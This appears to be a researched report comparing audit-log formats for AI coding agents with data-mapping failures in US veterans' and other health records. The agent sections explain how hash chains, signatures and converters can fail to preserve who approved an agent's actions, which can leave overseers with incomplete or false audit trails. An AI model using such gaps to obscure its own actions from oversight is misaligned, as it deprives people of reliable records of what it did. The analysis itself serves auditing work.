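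Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether structured fields help investigators. They created an artificial log of an attack and searched it for the policy check that mattered. A text search returned 79 events, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only that event. For a question about delegation, the text search returned 13 events, again with one relevant. The size of the advantage doesn't mean much, because the researchers wrote both the scenarios and the searches, and plain text search is a weak baseline. They also replayed five real runs of a coding agent to measure speed, but those runs contained no approvals or delegations, so the approval field has not yet been tested on real data.

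### What signatures and hash chains prove

Most of these proposals protect records with signatures and hash chains. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a record's exact contents, and a signature ties that hash to a private key. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the one before it, so editing an old record breaks the chain.

These methods work well against tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted and reordered events in a log of 10,000. A simple hash chain caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried. It missed changes to the last event because no later event could expose them. Adding a combined hash for each batch of events caught those changes too. They also had to publish a fingerprint of each batch on a public blockchain to catch an operator who keeps two versions of the log.

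A signature check can't show whether a converted copy means the same as the original. Suppose a signed source record shows that a standing rule approved a payment. One converter renames the field from "approver_kind" to "decision_source" and keeps the value. Another changes the value to "person". Both changes alter the record's hash, so the original signature fails for both copies, even though only the second change makes the record false.

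If a converter signs the new record with its own key, the signature will be valid, but it shows only that the converter wrote the record. An auditor could easily mistake it for proof that a person approved the payment.

If the company keeps the signed source record, an auditor can check its signature, rerun the published mapping on it and compare the result with the converted copy. A match proves only that the converter followed the mapping. A mapping that wrongly turns every "standing rule" into "person" would also produce a match.

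Conversion can also make a signature or hash impossible to check. Sharif's CSV export keeps each record's hash of the previous record, but that hash covers all of the previous record's fields, including optional ones that the listed CSV columns leave out. Every record in Sharif's sample log has such fields, so someone with only the CSV version of that log couldn't verify any of the hashes.

A hash may also cover less than a reader expects. In Sato's design, each OpenTelemetry span carries a hash of six fields, including the decision and the time but not the approver. If a collector changed the approver before the spans reached Sato's processor, the hash would still be correct. Sato warns readers not to treat it as covering the whole span.

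The experiment by Dai and colleagues showed that a protected log can still be incomplete. Aegis's records reach the highest of the four levels of protection in *Auditable Agents* but lack the upstream chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues also state that their recorder can't guarantee that every event reaches it.

### What the EU AI Act and ISO require

The European Union's AI Act requires much less detail than these drafts. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and support monitoring after it is on the market. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organization using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. None of these articles prescribes a file format, a delegation chain or a field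 for the kind of approver.

Article 12 has more specific rules for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Their logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify such a match separately. Sharif's "human_override" field holds only one operator, so a company would need two records to log both people. A converter that kept only the latest record would make a properly verified match look like a violation.

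The drafts are unreliable guides to the law. Sharif says that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognized standards, but that wording comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal and isn't in the final Act. Sharif's checklist also applies the rules for biometric systems to all high-risk systems. Sato's May version cites the paragraph on biometric systems as the source of a general duty to record human oversight, and tells companies they can refer to this mapping in their compliance documents.

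Sharif's August version also gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act applies in full. By then the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as *The National Law Review* (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys. Many agents, probably including a coding agent that deletes test databases, will never fall under these rules, but an agent that ranks job applicants generally will.

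ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard project on AI system logging. ISO's summary describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. The summary doesn't mention approvals or delegation. Sharif describes it as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, but that is the subject of ISO/IEC 5338. Following an ISO standard doesn't by itself create a legal presumption that a company complies with the AI Act. For that, the company needs to follow a harmonized European standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal.

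### One common format or many mappings

The simplest argument for a common format is that it reduces the number of mappings. If eight agent products send records to five monitoring products, direct conversion requires up to 40 mappings. With a common format, each product needs only one, for a total of 13.

A better argument for a common format is that it can make vendors record facts they currently leave out. *Auditable Agents* proves that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, an auditor can't determine whether the agent complied, however many events the log has. A common format can fix this by requiring the field at the source, but a mapping between schemas can't supply information that was never recorded.

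However, a common format can remove distinctions that existing products make. Codex has separate values for approvals by users, configuration and the automated reviewer. Sharif's standard fields for a decision have no equivalent, so a converter could record all three as "approve" with the outcome "success". If the industry adopted that format and discarded its original records, auditors might no longer be able to tell which of the three had approved an action in Codex.

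Common formats change too. Sharif's March version had no field for whether a record was written before or after the action, while the August version requires one. A converter that updates a March record has to either guess the value or leave the field empty, which breaks the new rules. Sato clarified how to compute the combined hash for a session after independent testers found three ambiguities, then replaced the method in the next version because of a security flaw. Even companies that agree on one format would need mappings between its versions.

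Different readers also have good reasons to want different formats. An engineer looking for a slow tool call doesn't need a signed delegation receipt, and a security team that already uses OCSF is unlikely to replace it just for agents.

The best compromise is probably a small set of common fields for approvals and delegation, which each agent's software would fill in when it writes the source record. Vendors could keep their own formats for everything else. The common fields should include the kind of approver and the full chain of actors, with each actor's type and company. Vendors could agree on these much more easily than on a complete audit format, and mappings would have fewer important facts to translate. But every conversion would still have to preserve those fields unchanged.

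## Two mapping failures in US veterans' health records

Vendors' documentation and sample records show how a conversion can go wrong, but health records provide better evidence of what happens to people when it does. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. In October 2020 it began replacing its record system, VistA, with a commercial system from Cerner, which Oracle bought in June 2022. The VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) has since investigated two serious mapping faults in the new system. One sent doctors' orders to a place where nobody looked, and the other attached the wrong identifiers to patients' drugs.

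### Orders sent to the unknown queue

To order an x-ray or a follow-up visit in the new system, a doctor chooses a location from a drop-down list. Each kind of order works only with certain locations, and Cerner was responsible for the mapping between them. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022) reports that at the first hospital to use the system, the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington, the list showed every location, including those that didn't match the order. If a doctor picked one of these, the software accepted the doctor's signature, showed the order as placed, and put it in a list called the unknown queue without sending anything to the clinic that should have acted on it.

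Between October 2020 and June 2021, more than 11,000 orders went to the queue. Of these, 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 were for other services, such as heart tests, referrals and follow-up appointments.

A location with no match is an unmapped value. The order stayed intact but lost its link to the clinic. Doctors received no notice of this, which Case (2022) called insidious in testimony to Congress for the VA OIG.

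The software gave no error because Cerner had designed the queue to catch undeliverable orders, so sending an order there didn't count as a failure. VistA handled the same mistake better. It showed the doctor an alert and wouldn't accept a signature on an invalid order.

Doctors had seen a confirmation, so they had little reason to look for a problem, and a clinic can't easily notice an order it never received. Hospital staff also couldn't open the queue, and until March 2022 they depended on a Cerner employee to send them a list of its contents. Cerner's staff could have noticed the problem, but patients noticed it first. Some asked about radiology appointments that nobody had scheduled, and a technician reported the missing orders on 28 October 2020, four days after the system went live. The next day, Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders, which staff had created while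 retyping radiology orders from VistA into the new system.

### Harm from the lost orders

In June 2021 the VA began a clinical review to make sure that staff had acted on the lost orders and to look for harm. Reviewers assessed 1,286 orders from 273 clinicians and identified 149 adverse events.

| Grade | Events | The VA's definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 2 | permanently reduced bodily function, disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care | a psychiatric follow-up that nobody scheduled |
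| Moderate | 52 | a longer hospital stay or a higher level of care | leg swelling that needed urgent care after an order for compression stockings went missing |
| Minor | 95 | no injury, longer stay or higher level of care | a 14-month wait for diabetes education and treatment |

In the major case, a psychiatrist ordered a follow-up in four weeks for a homeless veteran who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. The order went to the queue. Six weeks after the first appointment, the veteran called a crisis line with a plan for suicide and was admitted to a hospital's psychiatric unit.

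The grades measure the effect of the delay, so a very long delay can still count as minor. By the time the diabetes patient got an appointment, a doctor had also diagnosed kidney disease caused by diabetes. VA OIG doesn't attribute the kidney disease to the delay.

The 149 events may involve fewer than 149 people, because some patients had several orders in the queue, and one had 29. TechNation nevertheless quotes Case as saying the queue harmed nearly 150 veterans. The events are about 12% of the orders assessed, but VA OIG doesn't describe those orders as a random sample, so the rate may not apply to the rest.

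### Fixes and remaining orders

Cerner removed the unmatched locations from the list in September 2021, so doctors could no longer choose a location that the software couldn't use. An alert introduced in February 2022 warned any doctor who still tried to create an unmatched order. From March 2022, VA staff could also generate a report of the queue themselves, which helped them clear it but didn't keep new orders out.

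Orders continued to reach the queue, although the VA and VA OIG disagreed about how many.

| Date | Orders in the queue | Coverage | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 1,221 on average | Spokane | Cerner |
| May 2022 | 28 on average | Spokane | Cerner |
| 16 May 2022 | 206 | VA sites using the system | VA OIG |
| 23 June 2022 | 5 | Spokane | a VA health leader |
| 23 June 2022 | 522 | six medical centers | VA OIG |

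At a meeting on 23 June, the head of the VA's records project said that the work was complete and that the queue averaged 28 orders. VA OIG had found 522 that morning and treated the two figures as contradictory. Both could be correct if 28 was Cerner's average for Spokane alone, as a later VA memo suggests. If the count of 5 for Spokane is also right, the other 517 orders were at the other five centers. The fixes may have worked well in Spokane while newer sites, which had their own lists of locations, still had mapping gaps.

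### How the VA and Cerner explained the queue

Donald Remy, then the VA's deputy secretary, accepted both of VA OIG's recommendations but disputed much of the report. He described the queue as an ordinary failsafe and said orders went unfulfilled mainly because of human error, such as data entry mistakes. He said the 8,531 radiology orders shouldn't count because clinicians had created them by mistake for walk-in patients. He called the remaining 2,512 orders a "shared failure of process, not technology".

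Remy had a point about the failsafe, since catching an undeliverable order is better than discarding it. VA OIG agreed that the queue worked as designed, and hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest wanted to keep it once they knew how to use it. But human error is a weak explanation when the software offered doctors the wrong locations and then confirmed their choice. The radiology orders can't all have been harmless either, since staff found the problem through patients who were waiting for radiology. Still, 11,000 is the number of orders that went to the wrong place, not the number of patients who missed care.

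The VA was also slow to acknowledge harm. In December 2021, VA clinicians sent the head of the records project details of injuries. In April 2022, the same official told Congress there was no evidence the system had harmed any patients.

Cerner's leaders told VA OIG that every customer has the queue, and customers had discussed problems with it on Cerner's user forum as early as 2014. A Cerner vice president didn't know of anyone notifying the VA's project office about it before the system went live. After seeing VA OIG's draft, Cerner produced a document stating that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020. Both that leader and the leader's supervisor said they hadn't known about the queue. The document cited an email as the record of that approval, but the VA's project office couldn't produce the email when VA OIG asked for it.

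Remy cited meeting minutes from the same month as evidence that the VA knew. Even if a VA leader approved the queue, the doctors and schedulers who needed to check it didn't know it existed. According to TechNation, Oracle's leaders told Congress in July 2022 that the queue still needed technical changes.

### Wrong drug identifiers in a shared repository

The second fault affected patients who used both new and old sites. The VA gives every medication an identifying number. The number doesn't describe the drug, so nobody can tell by looking at it that it belongs to a different one. When a doctor at an old site prescribes something, VistA uses these numbers to check for dangerous interactions, allergies and duplicate prescriptions. For drugs prescribed at a new site, VistA gets the numbers from a shared database called the Health Data Repository.

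VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) traces how the wrong numbers reached VistA.

| Step | What happened | Drug information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor at a new site prescribed a drug | correct |
| 2 | The VA's mail-order pharmacy processed it with at least one other prescription and sent the drugs to the patient | correct |
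| 3 | The new system sent a message about the prescription to the repository | wrong number |
| 4 | The repository stored the message | wrong number |
| 5 | A doctor at an old site prescribed another drug, and VistA checked it against the repository | wrong number used in the check |

An error in the message instructions Oracle had coded gave different drugs the same number. For example, a patient might take warfarin, a blood thinner, and metformin, a diabetes drug. If both prescriptions reached the repository with metformin's number, and a doctor at an old site then prescribed aspirin, VistA would not detect the warfarin or warn about the risk of bleeding. If both had warfarin's number, VistA would warn about aspirin and warfarin, but it would also give a false warning about aspirin and metformin.

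This failure merges two values, so the repository can no longer distinguish the two drugs. It also puts a false statement in the record, because at least one of the drugs has a number that belongs to something else.

The transfer produced no error because the wrong number was in the right format and belonged to a real drug. Oracle had tested the connection using a plan from the VA's project office, but the plan covered only the transfer from the new system to the repository, not whether the data were accurate when an old site used them. If testers had compared a few mailed prescriptions with what VistA received, they could have found the fault before any patient was at risk.

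Doctors at the new sites couldn't have noticed the errors, because their records were correct. Patients received the right drugs, so they had no reason to complain. Doctors at the old sites had something to question only when a false warning appeared, because a missing warning looked the same as a safe prescription.

The error came to light on 31 March 2023, when a doctor at an old site prescribed a new drug and got a warning that it interacted with one from a new site. Staff there knew that the two drugs didn't interact, and VA specialists traced the warning to the repository the same day. The repository had been receiving wrong numbers since October 2020.

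### Patients at risk and manual checks

About 120,000 patients had wrong numbers in the repository. Around 67,000 of them had also received prescriptions at old sites, where the wrong numbers could have affected a safety check. When VA OIG reported in March 2024, the VA still didn't know whether any of them had been harmed.

VA OIG also gives a figure of about 250,000 patients, which covers the wrong numbers and other faults the VA found while investigating. Those faults left prescriptions and allergies missing, duplicated or incorrect in the repository. The VA couldn't tell whose data they had affected, so it classed everyone with a prescription or a recorded allergy at a new site as at risk. That was 190,000 people with prescriptions plus 126,000 with allergies, minus the 68,000 in both groups, or 248,000. The figure is an upper limit, and many of these patients may have had accurate records.

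On the evening of the discovery, the VA told old sites to replace the automatic checks with manual ones for any patient who had been to a new site. Before prescribing, clinicians had to check the patient's drugs for interactions themselves. Veterans often take 10 to 20 medications. For someone who takes 15, each new prescription means checking 15 possible interactions, as well as allergies and duplicates.

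A warning went to patient safety managers on 4 April, and a fuller notice followed in June. The VA confirmed that every site had received the June notice, but it had no process for verifying that clinicians did the manual checks. All 166 medical centers still on VistA had to rely on staff to remember these checks because of a fault in a system the centers didn't use.

Oracle corrected the message instructions on 7 April 2023, a week after the discovery, but the fix applied only to new prescriptions. The new system had the correct numbers all along, and the VA first asked Oracle to resend the old data with them, then withdrew the request in November 2023. Most VA prescriptions are valid for a year, so the VA decided to let the faulty records expire by April 2024. It later told VA OIG that it would mark the last of them inactive in August 2024. By choosing not to have the data resent, the VA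 left patients exposed to a known error for up to 16 months after its discovery.

### A missing prescription and a misleading button

One patient's case shows the danger of a gap in the repository, though the problem was a missing prescription rather than a wrong number. In spring 2023 a veteran with a brain injury entered a residential program at an old site. The injury kept the veteran's body from making enough cortisol, an essential hormone, so the veteran needed daily prednisone to replace it. The latest prednisone prescription, from a new site, hadn't reached the data the program's pharmacist used. Staff therefore thought the treatment had ended at least three months earlier and didn't prescribe prednisone.

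On the fifth day the veteran felt faint, had trouble concentrating and asked for prednisone. A nurse said it wasn't on the medication list. The veteran found the prescription on a phone and showed it to the nurse, who arranged a trip to the emergency room. Staff could also have seen the prescription in a separate viewing program, but nothing in the main record indicated that they needed to look there.

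When the veteran was admitted, VistA had also given a false interaction warning about another drug, and a nurse practitioner had overridden it on the grounds that the drug was a renewal of an existing treatment. Clinicians may not investigate a warning that looks wrong, so false warnings were an unreliable way to find the fault in the repository.

VA OIG also reports that nurses in Columbus, Ohio, misread a button marked "complete." They pressed it to show that they had finished reviewing a patient's medications, but the software made the prescription inactive without notifying the doctor. Nurses unintentionally canceled more than 1,000 medication orders for nearly 550 patients this way.

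### How the VA and Oracle responded to the pharmacy report

The VA agreed with all nine recommendations in the pharmacy report and was much less defensive than in its response to the first report. Tanya Bradsher, then the deputy secretary, wrote that the pharmacy software still needed work. The VA planned a redesigned connection to the repository for February 2025, partly because the original specification left out events such as prescription cancellations.

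The VA was less open with patients. A review team drafted a letter that mentioned "some issues" with how the two systems communicate and asked patients to bring their medications to appointments. The letter didn't explain the risk, and the plan described it as general safety advice instead of a formal disclosure. A VA health leader told VA OIG that avoiding the word "disclosure" could reduce the number of letters and avoid notices to Congress and the media. The plan was still marked as a draft when the team emailed it to managers in August 2023, and one site did nothing because it wasn't clear that the plan was final. The VA replied to VA OIG that it would explore other ways to reach patients, such as text and email, but the message was still mainly a reminder to bring their medications.

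Oracle's main response was the quick correction in April 2023. At a hearing in February 2024, Oracle's Sicilia told lawmakers that pharmacy had been the hardest part of the system to get right (EHRIntelligence, *VA OIG Flags Medication Safety Issues with Oracle Health EHR System*). By then Oracle had delivered six of seven priority pharmacy updates. Around the same time, Case (2024) told Congress that VA leaders had deployed the system at four more medical centers even though they had known about its medication problems since 2021.

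### The record system in 2025 and 2026

The VA halted most new installations in April 2023 and made an exception for one site in March 2024. Problems continued at the existing sites in 2025. The Spokesman-Review, Spokane's newspaper, reports that in August the system failed to record information about upcoming appointments. In September the VA told doctors and pharmacists not to use a dose-checking tool, because they couldn't tell which of its information was correct.

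Installations resumed in April 2026. In November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* that 13 more sites had gone live within six months, bringing the total to 19. The VA plans 26 more installations in 2027. VA officials told GAO that the first four of the new sites, in Michigan, were generally meeting their performance targets, but a survey of users wasn't finished.

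Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026) reported in January that the VA had not fully implemented 32 of VA OIG's recommendations. In November, GAO counted 11 of its own 18 recommendations as not fully implemented. In an August letter to the VA secretary, Baumgartner (2026), a member of Congress, acknowledged progress but listed open recommendations from other audits. An association of VA physicians and dentists has asked for independent safety reviews and a pause in rollouts, according to Graham (2026), in *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system rollouts*.

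These totals cover the whole program, so they don't show whether the queue or the repository still causes problems. The wrong drug numbers should be gone if the VA deactivated them as planned. The queue is harder to assess, because each new hospital has its own locations that someone must map. The system now runs at more than three times as many sites as it did in June 2022, when VA OIG found 522 orders waiting.

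### The same failures in an agent's records

An agent's approval record could go missing in the same way as an order in the unknown queue. A company's converter might have rules for "user" and "config" but none for Codex's "automated_reviewer". It would put records with that value in a table for unmatched entries and report that the conversion succeeded. If nobody knows about the table, an auditor will see commands that seem to have run without approval, although the approvals are stored there.

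The drug numbers are analogous to a valid approval number attached to the wrong action. For example, the developer Ortiz approves a test run, and a second later a standing rule allows the agent to delete a folder. The converter processes both records together and gives them the number of Ortiz's approval. Because that number refers to a real approval by a person, an automatic check that every deletion has a person's approval would pass, just as VistA's safety check could pass a dangerous prescription.

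The parallel is imperfect because a medical order is an instruction, while an audit record usually describes something that has already happened. Losing an order can injure a patient directly, whereas losing the record of an approval doesn't change what the agent did. But a patient waiting for an x-ray will eventually ask about it, which is how staff in Spokane learned of the missing orders within four days. Nobody waits for an approval record in the same way, so a similar fault in an agent's logs could go unnoticed until an investigator needs them.

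## What studies of health-record conversion have measured

The VA's two failures happened in one installation of one product, so they can't show how often conversions go wrong elsewhere. Researchers have measured conversion problems in patient summaries, laboratory codes, diagnosis codes and the records that English family doctors send each other. Their results range from no errors to a list of patients more than three times its correct length.

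### Patient summaries from certified products

When a US patient moves to a new doctor, the old doctor's record system can export a summary of the patient's record. In 2014 a federal incentive program began requiring these summaries to follow C-CDA (Consolidated Clinical Document Architecture), a format from the health standards organization HL7. A C-CDA summary contains text for people to read and codes for software to process.

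D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues (2014), in *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?*, collected 91 sample summaries from 21 products. They checked one summary from each product, looking at seven kinds of information, including medications, allergies and test results. They counted both errors that break the format's mandatory rules and differences that the rules allow, and found 615 in total, about 29 per product.

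| Problem | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Products differ on optional items | 161 | a test result without the code that marks it as normal |
| Wrong or missing code | 142 | the code for penicillin beside the word "codeine" |
| Wrong structure or identifier | 110 | a vaccine listed among the test results |
| Incorrect data | 97 | a dose of "40 mg" where the format called for "1", meaning one tablet |
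| Poor link between text and codes | 45 | an allergic reaction (cough) with no link to its cause (aspirin) |
| Same fact written differently | 52 | "every day" in hours in one sample and in days in another |
| Other | 8 | |

The penicillin code is valid but belongs to the wrong drug, like the wrong numbers in the VA's repository. If the entry records an allergy, a doctor reading the text will avoid codeine, but software reading the code will warn about penicillin.

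A product could pass the government's validator without using codes well. The validator, which checks mainly structure, found no errors in 10 of the 21 samples. D'Amore and colleagues also ran a scorecard, written by one of them, that checks codes and units. Scores averaged 63%, ranged from 23% to 100%, and did not correlate with the validator's results. Several vendors said they had concentrated on passing the validator.

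The figure of 615 includes permitted differences as well as errors, so it is not an error rate. For example, it includes 12 ways of writing a telephone number, which software can easily convert. It also counts a repeated problem only once for each kind of information in a sample. The patients were fictional, and the vendors either volunteered or had already published their samples. D'Amore and colleagues expected real hospitals to have more problems, which is plausible. They didn't test how receiving systems handle the differences.

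D'Amore's later study, *Interoperability Progress and Remaining Data Quality Barriers of Certified Health Information Technologies* (2018), examined a larger sample, consisting of test documents from 52 products certified to a newer version of C-CDA. It found that barriers remained despite progress, and again concluded that checking structure isn't enough. The sample doesn't cover every certified product because the researchers used whatever was available in January 2018, according to the *ccda samples* page, which holds the documents. HL7's *C-CDA Rubric Update 2018* (2018) includes a check that a code's displayed name fits its meaning, which should catch errors like the one with penicillin and codeine.

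Problems with shared use of the standard have continued. In 2022, *How Carequality, The Sequoia Project, and eHealth Exchange Support the Interoperable Exchange* still listed optional items, inconsistent terminology and ambiguous specifications as industry-wide difficulties. In a 2025 national survey, *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians*, fewer than a third of family doctors said they often received outside information automatically across data types. Even doctors who routinely received it often found it hard to locate or use. The survey measures doctors' experience, so it can't show whether these problems came from bad conversion, bad screen design or data that nobody sent.

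### Laboratory codes

LOINC is the main international code system for laboratory tests. Each code combines up to six facts: what the test measures, the kind of quantity, the timing, the sample, the type of result and sometimes the method. Glucose in urine is 2350-7 and glucose in blood is 2339-0, though a hospital might label both tests "glucose" in its own system.

In 2022, *Encoding laboratory testing data* compared the LOINC codes that five US medical centers had assigned to their tests with the codes that the equipment manufacturers recommended. The codes differed for 136 of 331 tests, or 41%. The five centers also differed from each other by much more than chance would explain.

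Fewer than 41% of the centers' codes may have been wrong, because in some cases the manufacturer could have made the mistake, or the laboratory might have chosen a less specific code that was still accurate. The figure also gives a rare test the same weight as one that the laboratory runs hundreds of times a day. But if one laboratory uses a general code and another uses a specific one, a search across hospitals for either code will miss some results, even when both codes are accurate.

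The damage from a wrong code depends on which of the six facts it changes. The first three examples in the table are invented, and D'Amore and colleagues found the last one in a sample summary.

| Mistake | Question it spoils | Question it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| A urine glucose test gets the code for blood glucose | Which patients had high blood sugar? | How many glucose tests did the laboratory run? |
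| A normal blood glucose of 5.5 mmol/L gets a code for results in mg/dL | Is the patient's blood sugar dangerously low? | Did the patient have a blood glucose test? |
| The code omits the method | Did the result change because the laboratory changed its method? | Did the patient have the test? |
| Body mass index has the outdated code 41909-3 instead of 39156-5 | Any search that uses only the current code | What does a doctor see in the text? |

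Choosing the right code is difficult because the six facts are rarely in one place. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, a 2026 study of cancer data, explains that the test's name may be in one field, the unit in another, and the sample or device elsewhere. Anyone who maps from a list of test names has to guess the other facts.

Hiring specialists may not help much. *Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC®) Applied to Microbiology* covers 53 hospitals in Taiwan, of which 26 did the mapping themselves and 27 paid a contractor. The hospitals' own staff mapped 82.6% of the codes and the contractors mapped 82.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures count all mapped codes, whether or not the mappings were correct. The project had a sensible way to settle errors. Common ones went into a shared list of questions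 and answers, harder ones went to a meeting, and those that local experts couldn't resolve went to the LOINC committee, so hospitals with the same problem could adopt the same solution.

### Diagnosis codes and the selection of patients

US hospitals record diagnoses mostly in billing codes, which changed from ICD-9-CM to the more detailed ICD-10-CM in October 2015. Researchers who want to run the same search on records from several countries can convert these codes to SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary that arranges terms from broad to narrow. The mappings come from a research initiative called Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), whose mappings cover 80 source vocabularies.

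Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts*, measured how converting health records from billing codes to SNOMED changes which patients a study selects. They applied nine existing definitions of patient groups, each a list of billing codes, to a New York hospital database with more than 5 million patients. They then converted the records to SNOMED, rewrote the definitions in SNOMED terms, and counted the patients the new search wrongly added or missed.

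The definitions mattered more than the records. The researchers wrote one set of definitions by hand and generated others automatically. The simplest automatic method replaced each billing code with its direct SNOMED match, and another also added every narrower term below that match. The table shows the total number of patients wrongly added or missed, for records in both billing systems.

| Patient group | Correct size | Written by hand | Direct matches | With all narrower terms |
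|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crohn's disease | 4,679 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Appendicitis | 9,920 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Heart failure, to include patients | 75,626 | 0 | 0 | 1,332 |
| Heart failure, to exclude patients | 75,958 | 0 | 1,332 | 0 |
| Type 1 diabetes | 27,935 | 23 | 175 | 943 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 14,547 | 19 | 1,378 | 1,359 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 9,793 | 25 | 25 | 25,151 |

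With definitions written by hand, four of the nine groups had no errors and the worst had an error rate of 0.26%. The conversion therefore added very little to the errors already in health records. Hripcsak and colleagues cite earlier findings that 14% of diagnosis codes are wrong and that doctors enter 0.5% of notes under the wrong patient.

Careless conversion did much worse. For rheumatoid arthritis, adding all narrower terms brought in 25,151 patients who didn't belong, probably because one of the original codes also covers other kinds of joint inflammation. The two heart failure rows show that no single automatic rule worked for every purpose. A study of heart failure needs to include only clear cases, while a study that excludes heart failure needs to identify anyone who might have it. Using only direct matches selected exactly the right patients for the first kind of study but missed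 1,332 for the second. Adding the narrower terms selected the right patients for the second kind but included patients who didn't belong in the first.

The errors that remained in the handwritten definitions came from merged values. The ADHD definition includes the billing code 314.0, "Attention deficit disorder of childhood", but excludes 314.00, the same disorder without mention of hyperactivity. Both codes convert to the same SNOMED term, so including that term in a search adds patients whom the definition excludes, while omitting it misses some who belong. Hripcsak and colleagues omitted the term because hospitals can't bill for 314.0 and so rarely use it. Their search missed 19 patients, whereas the direct matches, which included the term, wrongly added 1,359.

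For type 1 diabetes, 23 patients were missing because a SNOMED term for diabetic coma doesn't distinguish type 1 from type 2. They are only 0.08% of the group, too few to affect a study of how common the disease is, but they could be a large share of the cases in a study of diabetic coma. Hripcsak and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the missing patients were the most important ones, though they thought the codes that caused the problem were clinically unremarkable.

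Leaving definitions unconverted also caused errors. The original ICD-9 definitions missed up to 2.2% of patients when applied without any update to records that included ICD-10 codes. SNOMED's arrangement of terms also helped the researchers find heart failure diagnoses that the original definitions had omitted.

The study is limited to nine definitions in one database that was mostly ICD-9, and the researchers decided for themselves what the original authors would have wanted from ICD-10. Several of the researchers also belong to OHDSI, whose mappings they were testing. Writing a definition by hand took between an hour and two days.

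The 2022 British study *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* tested whether a single SNOMED term and everything below it could replace each list of older British codes for 276 diseases. This was possible for 257 diseases. Only 29 of the replacements selected exactly the same patients, and 135 scored above 0.9 on a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and extra patients. The shortcut seems good enough for a rough count of many diseases, but a researcher would need to check each replacement before relying on it.

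The number of imperfect code matches is a poor guide to how much a conversion affects search results. According to *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes*, more than 90% of the official 2009 mappings from ICD-10-CM to ICD-9-CM were approximate. Many approximate matches do no harm, because the search includes all the codes they combine.

A mapping can also change after someone has tested it. Dymshyts (2024) checked 599 patient definitions in OHDSI's library against later versions of its vocabularies. At least one relevant change affected 343 of them, or 57%. Updates had made 630 of the terms in these definitions non-standard, added 2,665 source codes and removed 854. These figures count changes to definitions, not patients, and many of the additions were improvements. A researcher who repeats an old search unchanged may still get different patients.

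### Degraded entries in English family doctors' records

When a patient in England registers with a new family doctor, a service called GP2GP transfers the patient's electronic record from the old practice. NHS England's *GP2GP transferred in records processing* reports more than 100,000 transfers a month. Practices use software from different suppliers, so the new practice's system may not recognize some of the codes in the record.

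An entry that the new system doesn't recognize becomes "degraded". The system keeps the original wording as text, replaces the code with one such as "Transfer-degraded drug allergy", and gives the practice a task to review the entry. For drug allergies, it also blocks all prescribing for that patient until someone has dealt with every degraded entry. This is an unusually strong way to flag an unmapped value, because staff can't ignore it for long.

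*GP Connect*, NHS Digital's guidance for a related service that lets systems read each other's records, defines a drug allergy as understood only if its code triggers the same prescribing checks as it did in the original system. If the allergy displays correctly but produces no warning, the receiving system must degrade it. The sending system must not degrade entries in advance, because only the receiving system can determine which entries it understands.

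As a separate safeguard for medications, repeat prescriptions arrive inactive and a prescriber at the new practice must approve them again, according to *Chapter 8b GP2GP Electronic Record Transfer*, a set of guidelines from around 2010. The guidelines describe the reliability of medication transfer as close to but below 100%. *Degraded codes in EMIS Web*, Primary Care IT's guide to one supplier's system, also describes degraded medications as rare.

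The text in a degraded entry is useful to a doctor but not to software. For example, if the new system doesn't recognize the unit of a blood test, it may store the result as text, and the result will be missing from searches and graphs. Codes that a practice has invented always degrade. Other details are lost entirely. A laboratory result can have up to four dates, but GP2GP keeps only the date the laboratory received the specimen.

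A 2026 study in Madrid, *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, compared the allergy lists of a hospital and of primary care and found that they agreed less often than expected by chance. In five cases, the allergy appeared only as text in the doctors' notes and on neither list. Nothing forced a review, and the prescribing software might give no warning. The study found no recorded harm to these patients.

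Nobody seems to have measured GP2GP's errors as thoroughly as Hripcsak and colleagues measured theirs. NHS England's guidance gives no figure for how many entries arrive degraded. In an online survey reported by Digital Health, 147 respondents from 146 practices rated a much higher proportion of their own records as accurate, complete and useful than of the records they received. The results didn't differ significantly between suppliers' systems. But respondents may have judged their own records generously, and the records they received could have been poor before the transfer.

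Mary Hawking, a doctor involved in that research, told Passi, a reporter for the medical magazine Pulse, that some errors in transferred records are far more dangerous than others. A patient wrongly recorded as allergic to penicillin would get another drug, which Hawking thought would do no harm, but a missing record of a severe reaction could lead to a fatal prescription. Hawking's view of the false allergy is too optimistic, since the other drug may work less well. The difference in severity is still large, and it justifies blocking prescriptions when an allergy record is degraded but not when a consultation heading is.

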